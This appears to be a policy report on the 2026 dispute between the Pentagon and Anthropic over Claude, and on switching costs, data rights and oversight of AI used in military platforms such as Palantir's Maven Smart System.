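Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Michael wrote that the question raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

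On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would let the department exclude its products from sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, which would imply that the department could not do without a company it was also threatening to label a risk.

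Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no law authorised him to impose that ban. In early March the department completed the paperwork and gave its offices 180 days, until about the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. Michael was still negotiating, and on 4 March he emailed Amodei that they were "very close".

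### What the courts decided

Hegseth relied on a 2010 law and a 2018 law. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that a company excluded under the 2018 law can take its case to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore sued there, and also in a federal district court in San Francisco.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Law | Result |
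|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | San Francisco | 2010 | Judge Rita Lin suspends the designation and the orders by Trump and Hegseth |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | 2018 | Three judges leave the exclusion in force while they hear the case |
| 27 August | San Francisco | 2010 | Lin rules the designation unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | 2018 | The judges uphold the exclusion by two votes to one |

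In March Lin found evidence of "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", or punishment of Anthropic for its speech, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. She left the department free to move to other suppliers by lawful means. In April the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court agreed to hear the case quickly.

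At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and that the Pentagon had needed to act fast. Anthropic's lawyer answered that a department that did not trust Claude could stop buying it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Lin's August ruling relied partly on the fact that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down Claude once it is running on a military system. The government first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but by the summer it argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. It also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The 2010 law concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that a company arguing openly about contract terms does not fit that description.

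Lin also found faults in the procedure. The department had not explained why milder measures would fail. Its risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although department rules assigned the job to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, without first giving the company a hearing. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

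The D.C. Circuit reached a different result in September because the 2018 law is worded more broadly. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, and two judges held that this requires no hostile motive. They accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but reasoned that it shapes each new version through training and that the department cannot rely for ever on models "trapped in amber". They also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break to avoid examining every contractor's use of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought "manipulate" meant deliberate deception because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage".

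The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law, so the two interpretations are compatible. The findings on motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, whereas the majority found that it acted because the company refused an essential contract term.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Going into December, the Pentagon could therefore still use the 2018 law to exclude Claude from its own systems and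 from its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling had removed the 2010 designation and the legal basis for the wider ban on Claude's use by federal agencies.

### What it takes to replace a model

Civilian agencies removed Claude quickly. The General Services Administration suspended it on a shared government AI service on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it within a week. Staff who used it as a chatbot could switch to another. Removing a model from a platform is harder when other software depends on its answers.

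Suppose a command has built a tool in MSS that reads intelligence reports and maps every mobile missile launcher they mention. Before another company's model can do this job, security officials must approve it for the network and engineers must connect it to the platform. Someone must then check the prompt, the written instructions that tell the model what to look for and how to answer. If the new model writes "two" where the mapping software requires the number 2, the launchers may never appear on the map.

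Next, the command has to test the new model's answers. Say it has 500 old reports that each mention a launcher. Claude finds 460 of them and the new model finds 470, so the new model is better overall. But it misses 25 that Claude finds, perhaps because they use an unusual abbreviation. Analysts who have learned where Claude goes wrong would have to learn where to double-check the new model.

Part of this work would be necessary even if the department stayed with Anthropic. Each new version of Claude is a separate model that replaces the old one, so engineers cannot update it like ordinary software. According to the District Court, the department and its cloud hosts test every version before use. In the table below, the rows on approval and testing are based on the court's account, and the others are estimates.

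| Task | Newer version of Claude | Another company's model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the company for classified work | Already done | Needed if it has no clearance |
| Approve the model for the network | Needed | Needed |
| Connect it to the platform | Small changes | New connection, unless Palantir has one |
| Rewrite prompts and workflows | Some | Probably more |
| Test its answers | Needed | Needed |
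| Retrain users | A little | Probably more |

The cost of switching suppliers is only the difference between the two columns. It should fall once several companies have clearance and the command has a good set of test reports it can reuse for the next model.

Trade associations told Lin that their member contractors might also have to re-engineer products and did not know what to do about work that Claude had helped produce. For instance, if Claude wrote a tenth of a program's code, disconnecting the model would leave that code in place. At least one company, which had a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

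### Had the Pentagon replaced Claude by October?

On 19 March Reuters reported that military users said dropping Claude was "not so easy". The same month Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that its products were integrated with Anthropic and would "probably" work with other language models in future. Palantir also describes its software as compatible with many models. The two statements are consistent if the software could accept other models but the classified networks did not yet have them.

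OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, also agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. These agreements did not automatically make the companies' models available in MSS, and CSIS could not tell which models, if any, would be added.

On 11 October Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in a television interview that Claude had "already been replaced" without any effect on operations. He said the Pentagon now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can download and run themselves. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) also reports his claim that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. Sankar is well placed to know what runs in MSS, but his company benefits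 if customers believe that switching is easy.

Two weeks later, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Their doubt is reasonable, but both reports they cite as evidence of continuing difficulty are from March. Even if the removal was hard then, it could have been complete by October, a month after the 180-day deadline.

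Other models most likely now do most or all of Claude's work in MSS, but it is unknown whether they do it equally well. "No operational impact" could mean that analysts work as fast and as accurately as before, or only that no operation had to stop. The department could settle this by publishing the old and new models' results on the same tests, at least for unclassified tasks.

The Defense Department may also not have completely replaced Anthropic's models. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April.

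If Sankar is right, the change took at most seven and a half months. The Army, by contrast, never carried out its plan to replace Palantir's Vantage platform. It was under less pressure, since no president had ordered it to leave Palantir, but the two cases fit the idea that a model is easier to replace than the platform around it.

### Who gains when models are easy to replace

Competition between models should lower their price. Suppose an agency pays $40 million a year for the only model approved for its network, and the price falls to $10 million after three more companies win approval. Either the agency or the platform's owner could keep the $30 million saved each year.

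Palantir could try to capture the $30 million saving by charging more for its platform. If a rival platform can run the same models, the agency would save the same amount there, so Palantir's highest premium would still depend only on the cost of leaving, which was $27.7 million a year in the earlier example. But if the three new models are approved only inside Palantir's platform, an agency that left would go back to paying $40 million for a model, so Palantir could charge up to $57.7 million a year more than its rival.

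The department's own agreements with AI companies therefore matter, because they could let it use the same models outside MSS. A portal such as GenAI.mil gives staff another way to use them. Open-weight models also help, since an agency can keep a copy and retrain it without the original supplier. In its 2025 guidance on intellectual property, the subject of Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, the Pentagon also sought rights to modify AI systems.

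Easy replacement lets the agency drop a model that becomes expensive or outdated. But each tool that users build in Palantir's software adds to what they would have to rebuild if they left Palantir, even if they change the tool's model every year. Toh and Mullins argue that the deeper dependence is on MSS itself, which they say Palantir owns and licenses to the military. The Marine Corps, however, describes MSS as government-owned.

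### A supplier's limits and a government's penalties

A supplier that restricts how its product is used can limit the lawful actions of an elected government, and voters cannot remove the supplier. The restrictions here had been in the contract from the start, and the court record contains no instance of Anthropic stopping a military use. The danger was greater because the department had no other model ready when a war began. With a second approved model, the department could refuse terms it disliked and buy elsewhere, as Lin said it was entitled to do.

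The department's worry about training is also reasonable. A supplier could make a future model less willing to help with certain tasks, and tests might miss the change. This risk applies to any supplier whose model the department cannot retrain, so replacing Anthropic with OpenAI or Google does not remove it.

Under the 2018 law, the department can go beyond declining to buy Claude and keep it out of other companies' work for the military. A practical reason to do so is that a contractor's product might otherwise bring Claude back into a system from which the department had removed it. But lawyers at Blank Rome have advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The risk of losing other customers too gives suppliers a strong reason not to argue with the government about terms.

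Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If AI companies respond by avoiding military work, the department will have fewer models to choose from and could become dependent on one supplier again. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI reportedly negotiated a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". If a supplier's contract permits every lawful use, limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons have to come from the law and the department's own policies, and someone other than the supplier has to enforce them.

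## Contract terms and technical rules meant to prevent lock-in

Anthropic used its contract to limit what the Pentagon could do with Claude. An agency can also use a contract to protect itself, by securing the code, documents and help it would need to leave a supplier. The starting point is data rights, the government's licence to use, change and share the software and technical data that a contractor supplies.

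### Who paid for the software

A company that develops software for the Defense Department normally keeps ownership, and the department gets a licence. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) explains that the breadth of the licence generally depends on whose money paid for the development. For software that is not commercial, defence procurement rules set three standard levels:

| Who paid | Licence | What the department can do |
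|---|---|---|
| The government alone | Unlimited rights | Use it, change it and give it to anyone for any purpose |
| Both sides | Government-purpose rights | Use it, change it and give it to other contractors, but only for government work |
| The company alone | Restricted rights | Run and modify its own copies, and share them outside government only in narrow circumstances |

If a company spent $2 million and the Defense Department $1 million on a tool that forecasts breakdowns, the department would get government-purpose rights. It could give the code to a rival and pay the rival to maintain it, but the rival could not sell the tool to an airline. The department's rights would become unlimited after five years unless the two sides had agreed otherwise. Different clauses usually give civilian agencies unlimited rights in whatever a contractor first produces under the contract.

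The government normally buys commercial software under the seller's ordinary licence, if that licence complies with federal law and meets the agency's needs. The Army buys Palantir's platform as a commercial product. It could pay subscription fees for ten years without gaining any right to the source code, because the fees cover the use of a finished product, not its development.

*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) points out that these licences can restrict software to particular programmes, users or environments. A Navy office that licensed a model for use on ships might have to renegotiate before the Army could use it. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, proposes a standard clause that would let every part of the department use, modify, test and redeploy the AI it buys. The department can also try to buy broader rights. *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, a guide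 by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns contractors that they may face such requests even for commercial products.

A licence to change a program also doesn't guarantee that an agency will get a copy of the source code. Unless the contract requires the company to deliver the code, the agency may be unable to make changes.

### What the brigade could take with it

The rule that counts a tank as ready within 72 hours is a few lines of code, but its legal status depends on who wrote it and under which contract. If an Army captain wrote it, the government can use it however it likes. If a contractor's engineer wrote it under an order that paid for custom development, the Army would normally have unlimited rights. If the same engineer wrote it as part of a commercial subscription, the Army's rights depend on the licence, which may not mention customers' rules.

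The table applies the same reasoning to the rest of the brigade's system. Its entries are only the likely outcomes, because a contract can change most of them.

| Part of the system | Likely legal position | What the brigade could reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records | The government's own | All of them |
| Custom data pipelines | Unlimited rights if government money alone paid for them; otherwise the contract decides | The code, after replacing calls to the supplier's libraries |
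| Ontology definitions | The brigade controls those it wrote; the supplier licenses its ready-made templates | Its own definitions, rewritten in another format |
| Applications | As for pipelines, but the tools that run them stay under the supplier's licence | Separate source code; screens built with the platform's own tools need rebuilding |
| Tuned AI model | The government's examples, the developer's original model, and an adjusted model whose status the contract must settle | The examples; the model only with a copy and a suitable licence |

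A tuned model is the hardest case. If the brigade corrects 5,000 maintenance reports and a company uses them to adjust its language model, the adjusted weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, reflect the work of both. Without a contract term covering those weights, the brigade could take its reports to another company but might have to pay for the tuning again.

An agency can even lack rights to an AI system's outputs. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought an AI system that assesses damage after disasters. Officials told GAO that they could not share the system's outputs with other federal and state partners that help with disaster recovery, because they had not obtained certain data rights when they awarded the contract.

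### Open interfaces and shared definitions

Even an agency with broad rights needs other companies' products to connect to its systems. Federal law therefore requires major defence acquisition programmes to follow the modular open systems approach (MOSA), which uses replaceable parts with open interfaces. An interface is the agreed form in which two parts exchange information. If the Maven Smart System (MSS) published the form in which it sends fuel levels, any company could write a fuel-tracking application that read them. According to War on the Rocks, Congress strengthened the definition of MOSA in the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act to require systems to offer non-proprietary, machine-readable interfaces.

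In a January 2026 memo on AI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told programme managers to enforce the modular open systems approach (MOSA). Courtney quotes the memo as requiring them to publish enough documentation for other companies to connect "without prime contractor support". An agency can test whether the documentation is sufficient by asking an outside company to connect. But connecting an application to a platform is much easier than replacing the platform, and even the consultants who copied part of a Foundry pipeline had to consult Palantir. The memo also created a board that can waive non-statutory requirements, so a programme outside the MOSA law might get permission to ignore the order.

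Another limit, Kamien argues, is that MOSA governs how systems exchange data but not how they define it, so two platforms could comply fully and still use definitions that only their suppliers control. In the brigade's case, the interface might specify that a tank's status is either 1 or 0. A replacement platform that ignored crews when judging readiness would use the same format but report three ready tanks instead of two.

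Congress has begun to address definitions separately. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1504 of the act, which creates a department-wide working group on data ontologies. If the group agreed on one definition of a ready tank, the Army could require every supplier to use it, and would then have less data to remap when it changed platforms. It would still have to rebuild its actions, permissions and screens.

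Agreeing on definitions will be slow. Kamien describes the Joint Doctrine Ontology, a project from the 2010s that translated official military definitions into machine-readable form. The project showed that the method works, but also that military doctrine leaves room for human interpretation where software needs an exact rule. He adds that the new framework is at an early stage and does not yet include the command platforms that need it most.

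Section 1509 of the act limits funding for a related effort, CJADC2, which is meant to connect sensors, weapons and commanders, until the secretary provides a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress. The Congressional Research Service mentions no such condition for the ontology group.

For intelligence agencies, section 6602 directs senior technology officials to identify common AI systems that other agencies could reuse, and to adopt contract terms that support reuse. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, the advocacy group ARI welcomes the provision's emphasis on interoperability and competition. Reuse should reduce duplicate purchases, but it also makes every agency that reuses a product dependent on its supplier.

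Some members of Congress wanted "right to repair" language in the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, but the final act omitted it. The House Armed Services Committee's *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark* proposed an ombudsman for intellectual property, voluntary mediation by experts, and wider authority to reverse-engineer prototypes. Mediation could help in a dispute like the one between the New York police and Palantir over file formats, but this bill covers only defence. The Senate had its own bill, S. 4784, cited in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, and both chambers would have to agree to these proposals for them to become law.

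### Guidance on buying AI

In August 2025 the Department of Defense published a guide to intellectual property in AI programmes, supplementing its April *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025). Trope counts nine references to retraining models in the supplement's 15 pages. The supplement advises offices that plan to retrain a model, or move it to another platform, to work out how they will secure rights to the training data, the weights and the supporting documents.

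In the dispute over Claude, the weights and a licence to retrain them would have let the department adapt its own copy instead of relying on Anthropic for each new version. It would also have needed the engineers and computers to do so.

Trope criticises the guide for not saying who would do the retraining. A developer might agree to retrain its own model for a new mission but refuse to let the department or a competitor do it. The guide also warns that buying AI as a service adds complexity. Under a service contract, the model may stay on the supplier's computers, leaving the agency with no copy to retrain. Most of the contracts and agreements GAO examined in its 2026 review were for services.

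Guidance for agencies across the government comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management. Its memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, covers the whole life of an AI purchase. GAO lists what agencies should encourage companies to offer in their bids:

- knowledge transfer, so that the agency's own staff learn how the system works;
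- data and models that the agency can move elsewhere;
- clear licensing terms; and
- transparent pricing.

Transparent pricing would be especially useful for offers such as the $1 chatbots if it required the supplier to state the price for the second year. The contract should cover the use of government data, intellectual property, privacy and lock-in. When an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should work with the supplier to carry out the terms on rights and data. The supplier has to carry out these terms only if they were in the original contract.

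The memorandum exempts national security systems. Under federal law, these include systems used for intelligence, weapons and the command of military forces, but generally not routine business systems such as payroll and logistics. MSS is almost certainly exempt, while a chatbot that answers questions about veterans' benefits is not. Vantage, which combines business and readiness data, may or may not be exempt. The Pentagon can still adopt the same terms voluntarily for exempt systems, and its guide recommends some of them.

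### Whether officials follow the rules

GAO's 2026 review covered 13 AI acquisitions and 44 contracts and agreements. Officials at all five agencies it studied said establishing data ownership and intellectual property rights was difficult. At the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, officials in the Maven office had struggled before awarding contracts to decide which rights they needed, a choice that would affect future competition. The office held a two-day meeting of lawyers, programme staff and contracting officials to discuss the question, but afterwards they still wanted more training on clauses for AI contracts. A smaller office would probably find the task harder than Maven, one of the Pentagon's best-known AI programmes.

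Agencies awarded all of the contracts in GAO's review by February 2025, two months before OMB issued its memorandum, so the review is not a test of the memorandum. But GAO did find a weakness that could limit the memorandum's effect. OMB wants agencies to share what they learn, including useful contract terms, through an online repository, but the Defense Department, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration were not systematically collecting those lessons. Officials explained that agency policy did not require it. All four agreed to change their policies, though until they do, another agency could easily repeat FEMA's mistake.

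There is more evidence from weapons programmes, where data-rights rules are older. In its 2025 review, GAO examined the F/A-18 and F-35 fighters, the Littoral Combat Ship, the Stryker armoured vehicle and the Virginia-class submarine. Pentagon policy requires each programme to have an intellectual property strategy. The F/A-18 had none, and the other four programmes' strategies lacked required elements. GAO had recommended a strategy for the F-35 in 2014, and the programme released it in July 2025.

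All five programmes depended on a single supplier for some maintenance. F/A-18 maintainers spent more than a decade trying to buy the data rights for certain radio-frequency cables. They considered reverse-engineering the cables but decided it would cost too much, and now take replacements from grounded aircraft.

GAO chose programmes with known data-rights problems, so five out of five is not a typical rate. A better guide is a Pentagon survey of more than 200 programmes, half of which reported gaps in data or rights that hindered competition or the government's own maintenance. Respondents also said that inadequate technical data, software or licence rights were the basis for most sole-source justifications. An office that fails to obtain rights in the first contract may therefore be unable to hold a competition for the second.

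DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) audited four Air Force programmes and found that three had no specific evidence of how they had defined and checked their data requirements. One of the four did not consistently put the licence rights from its strategy into its contracts. The auditors blamed this on Air Force officials not requiring staff to attend training on the subject.

Officials must also check what suppliers deliver. The F/A-18 office examines five per cent of the items in each delivery and returns the whole delivery if it finds an error. It rejects 80 per cent of deliveries because the contractor's markings, which state how the government may use a document, are improper. A wrong marking can discourage an office from using something it has already paid for. GAO also warns that an office with poor records might buy the same rights twice.

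An Air Force tool that searches old contracts for data rights saved the Global Hawk drone programme an estimated $1.75 million in labour. By February 2025 programmes could no longer use it, because no office wanted to pay for a tool that benefited everyone. The Department of Defense has made progress on the written rules. *Intellectual Property Cadre*, a page from the department's advisers on intellectual property, lists a new edition of the manual on contractors' data, the first update since 1993.

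### The suppliers' objection

Suppliers object that broad demands for rights discourage investment. A company that funds its own product expects to recover the cost over many sales. If the government can give the source code to a rival, the company may lose all its later government work, so it will either charge for that loss up front or decline to bid. Trope expects many AI developers to refuse contracts that let the Pentagon retrain their models without restriction, because the models are often their most valuable secrets.

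GAO accepts part of this argument. It says asking for more rights than a programme needs can raise costs or drive bidders away, and that officials sometimes ask for too much because they cannot predict what they will need. In the Pentagon's survey, nearly half of the respondents said the price suppliers proposed for data, software or rights was not fair and reasonable. Suppliers might reply that buyers underestimate how much business they are asking a company to give up.

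Asking for too few rights can also cause problems. The department's 2001 guidance was that officials should acquire only the rights they absolutely needed. In 2006, GAO found that the Air Force lacked the rights to set up its own core maintenance for the C-17 transport aircraft, and that some subcontractors had declined to supply the data it needed.

The theory of switching costs limits how much an agency should pay for better terms. In the earlier invented example, halving the agency's cost of leaving reduced the most its supplier could overcharge over five years by $60 million in today's money. The agency might sensibly pay $15 million for export tools, documentation and help with a move, but it should not pay $200 million for the platform's full source code, which it may not have the engineers to maintain.

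An agency can often avoid the conflict by asking for less than source code. To replace a platform, it mainly needs its own data, definitions and custom code, and a description of how they fit together. It can also negotiate a special licence, such as one that lets another contractor see the technical documents only while the agency is changing platforms. The best time to agree a price for these rights is before the first award, when the supplier still has competitors. The agency can include the extra rights in the contract as an option and pay for them only if it needs them.

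### Terms that make leaving cheaper

Pentagon guidance already covers part of this. Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* tells managers to plan for moving software to another contractor or the government, and to mark the transition in the product's schedule. The following terms would make such a plan binding on the supplier. The amounts are the invented moving costs from the earlier example.

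| Contract term | Cost it reduces |
|---|---|
| A full export of data and definitions, with a written key to the format | Mapping data: $30 million |
| Source code for all custom work, with government-purpose rights, and a readable description of every action and permission | Rebuilding applications: $50 million |
| Security documents for each connection, and cooperation with a successor's approval before the old contract ends | Security approval: $15 million |
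| Training for government engineers until they can explain and change the rules themselves | Training staff: $10 million |
| Optional six-month extensions at a price fixed in advance | Running two platforms: $15 million |
| Test questions and tuning examples that the agency keeps, and a list of each model's components and licences | Replacing an AI model |
| A trial migration before each major renewal | Uncertainty about all of these costs |

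Several of these terms have precedents. The New York police asked Palantir for a format key, and the Army's 2024 Vantage contract included six-month extensions and a duty to move workflows to a successor. The list of model components comes from Courtney, who wants every AI system to have a record of its parts, test results and the government's rights in each. Security approval also depends on how quickly the government acts, and the fiscal 2026 act orders mandatory timelines for officials who approve cloud-hosted software.

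The trial migration is the most important term, because a supplier can formally meet the others and still deliver a file that nobody can use. The agency would choose one working application, such as the brigade's readiness screen, and ask engineers independent of the supplier to rebuild it on another product. The engineers would get the exported records, the definitions, the 72-hour rule and the written descriptions, but no help from the supplier beyond what the contract promised.

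Both versions would then run on the same records for a month. They should list the same tanks as ready, send the same orders for parts and hide the same personnel records from mechanics. If the new version counted three ready tanks where the old one counted two, the engineers would look for the missing rule about crews. The supplier would have to correct any fault in its export before the agency took up the next option year.

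If the rebuild took 600 hours at $150 an hour, the trial would cost $90,000 in labour. An agency with 40 similar applications could estimate that rebuilding them all would cost $3.6 million, or somewhat less if the applications shared data connections. One application is a small sample, so the agency should choose a difficult one for the next trial. Even a rough figure would help at contract renewal, because officials could compare the supplier's price with a measured cost of leaving.

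## Who checks military use

Good contract terms would help the Defense Department leave a supplier, but they would not stop an analyst from marking the wrong vehicle as a missile launcher. Several groups could catch that mistake, or the fault that caused it, at different points in a platform's life.

| Who checks | When | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security officials | Before the software joins a network, and during use | Code scans, user permissions, activity logs | Its use on the network |
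| Operational testers | Before wide use | Performance in realistic exercises | Nothing directly; they report to the secretary and Congress |
| Lawyers and senior reviewers | Before the military develops or fields a weapon | Its design and intended use | Development or fielding |
| Commanders | During an operation | The platform's screens and their staff's advice | A particular strike |
| Inspectors general and GAO | Usually afterwards | Records and interviews | Nothing directly; they make recommendations |
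| Congressional committees | Each budget year | Testimony, reports and secret briefings | Funding |

### A security official's warning

Officials who grant the authority to operate can keep a system off a network. In August 2025 the U.S. Army warned that it was taking offline financial systems that failed security inspections until their owners fixed them, according to its *Denial of Authorization to Operate for Internal Controls Over Financial Reporting Systems* (2025).

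A month later an Army security official criticised a much more prominent system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril had won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. The official, Gabriele Chiulli, was responsible for the prototype's security approval, and wrote in an internal memo on 5 September that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". The Reuters report *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025) describes the faults.

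Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job, and the system did not log what they did. In the brigade example, a mechanic could have read the crew's personnel records without anyone finding out. The prototype also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not checked. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 that still needed assessment. Chiulli thought an enemy might gain "persistent undetectable access". ExecutiveGov also quotes the memo's complaint about a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

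Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that the companies had already dealt with the problems. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army rank and reduce the weaknesses. Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform", which may be true but doesn't address the memo's main complaint. Foundry can restrict records by user and keep audit logs, but these features protect a combined system only if the other applications respect them.

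The Army has since tightened its checks. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. During one test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it. Some soldiers still lost access to parts of the system because of poor connections, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup. These accounts come from Army officials responsible for the system, and Axios mentions no independent retest of the access controls and logs.

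The memo is good evidence that an internal check can find serious faults early and describe them bluntly, but weaker evidence that it can slow a programme that leaders want. By the end of September Anduril was publicising a live-fire exercise with the prototype. In June 2026 the Army put the company in charge of NGC2's shared data layer, with Palantir as its partner, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). The repairs may have justified that decision, but the public knows about the faults only because journalists saw the memo.

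### Fewer testers

A secure system can still give wrong answers. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven's models correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 per cent in snow, compared with 84 per cent for soldiers. The models have probably improved since then, but only a realistic test would show by how much. In 2021 an Air Force system detected only 25 per cent of missile threats because the test footage came from a different angle than its training footage, a fault that a demonstration with familiar footage would not have revealed.

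The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose 2012 test exposed the faults in the Army's intelligence platform, oversees operational testing of major weapon systems. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". He expected to save $300 million a year and get weapons to troops faster. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. These figures imply that it lost about 70 per cent of its civilian staff, more than the halving of staff that Toh and Ayoub describe.

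Most of the $300 million saving presumably comes from the contractors who supported the office, whom Hegseth also removed. The 96 posts he cut could account for all of it only if each cost more than $3 million. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects of the cuts at the request of a Senate committee. Remaining staff said they had to cover more programmes, or fields they did not know well. GAO also found that the end of one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

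The office also oversees fewer programmes. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) says the oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173. Breaking Defense gives 173 as the starting figure and says 90 were removed. Since 265 minus 90 is 175, 173 is more likely the number left. Some of the removed programmes had ended or merged with others, so not every removal means a weapon escaped scrutiny.

New technology often reaches troops by a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. Military Times (2026) reports that DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of these programmes, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110. Some DOT&E staff told GAO they feared that the armed services might choose this route to avoid testing.

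Hegseth's concern about duplication has some basis, because each service also tests its own equipment. But a service may want a particular result, as in 2012, when Army officials removed praise for Palantir from a test report. An independent tester would have protected Palantir as well as the soldiers.

### Why a human click can avoid senior review

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets the Pentagon's rules for autonomy in weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

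Before anyone develops an autonomous weapon, senior officials must check that its design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Before the military fields it, they must review it again to check that troops can use it lawfully. Toh and Ayoub explain that the Congressional Research Service reads the human judgment standard as covering broader decisions about how, when and where to use a weapon, so it doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

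A drone that fires at any vehicle a detection model labels a missile launcher is an autonomous weapon, so it needs senior review unless an exemption applies. Using the same model in the Maven Smart System (MSS) does not clearly require that review, because an analyst confirms the detection and an officer orders the strike. Since a person selected the target, the missile is at most part of a semi-autonomous weapon, and the software that recommended the target may not count as a weapon at all.

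That distinction does not account for how carefully the analyst looks. An analyst who must check 240 detections in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each, and people under pressure tend to trust a computer's answer. Toh and Ayoub describe press investigations that found that some Israeli analysts accepted AI-generated targets in Gaza without checking them, although the Israeli military says its analysts verify such intelligence. The software and rules differ from those of MSS, but American analysts could also come to approve targets out of habit.

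Ordinary legal review may leave the same gap. Military lawyers examine new weapons because the law bans some outright, including any that are indiscriminate by nature. They would review the missile, but not necessarily the software that ranked the targets. A lawyer can also advise the commander on a particular strike, but relies on much of the same information as the commander.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes classifying software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Toh and Ayoub suggest that Congress consider extending senior review to some semi-autonomous systems. A very broad rule could slow harmless tools such as maps, so the review might start with software that labels or ranks targets.

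Senior review also has exemptions, including one for "urgent military need", a term the directive does not define. In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever needed the review. In 2023 it declined to say whether any had, according to DefenseScoop (2023). Congress now requires notice of waivers, under a law reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. But a platform outside the review needs no waiver, so Congress would receive no notice about it.

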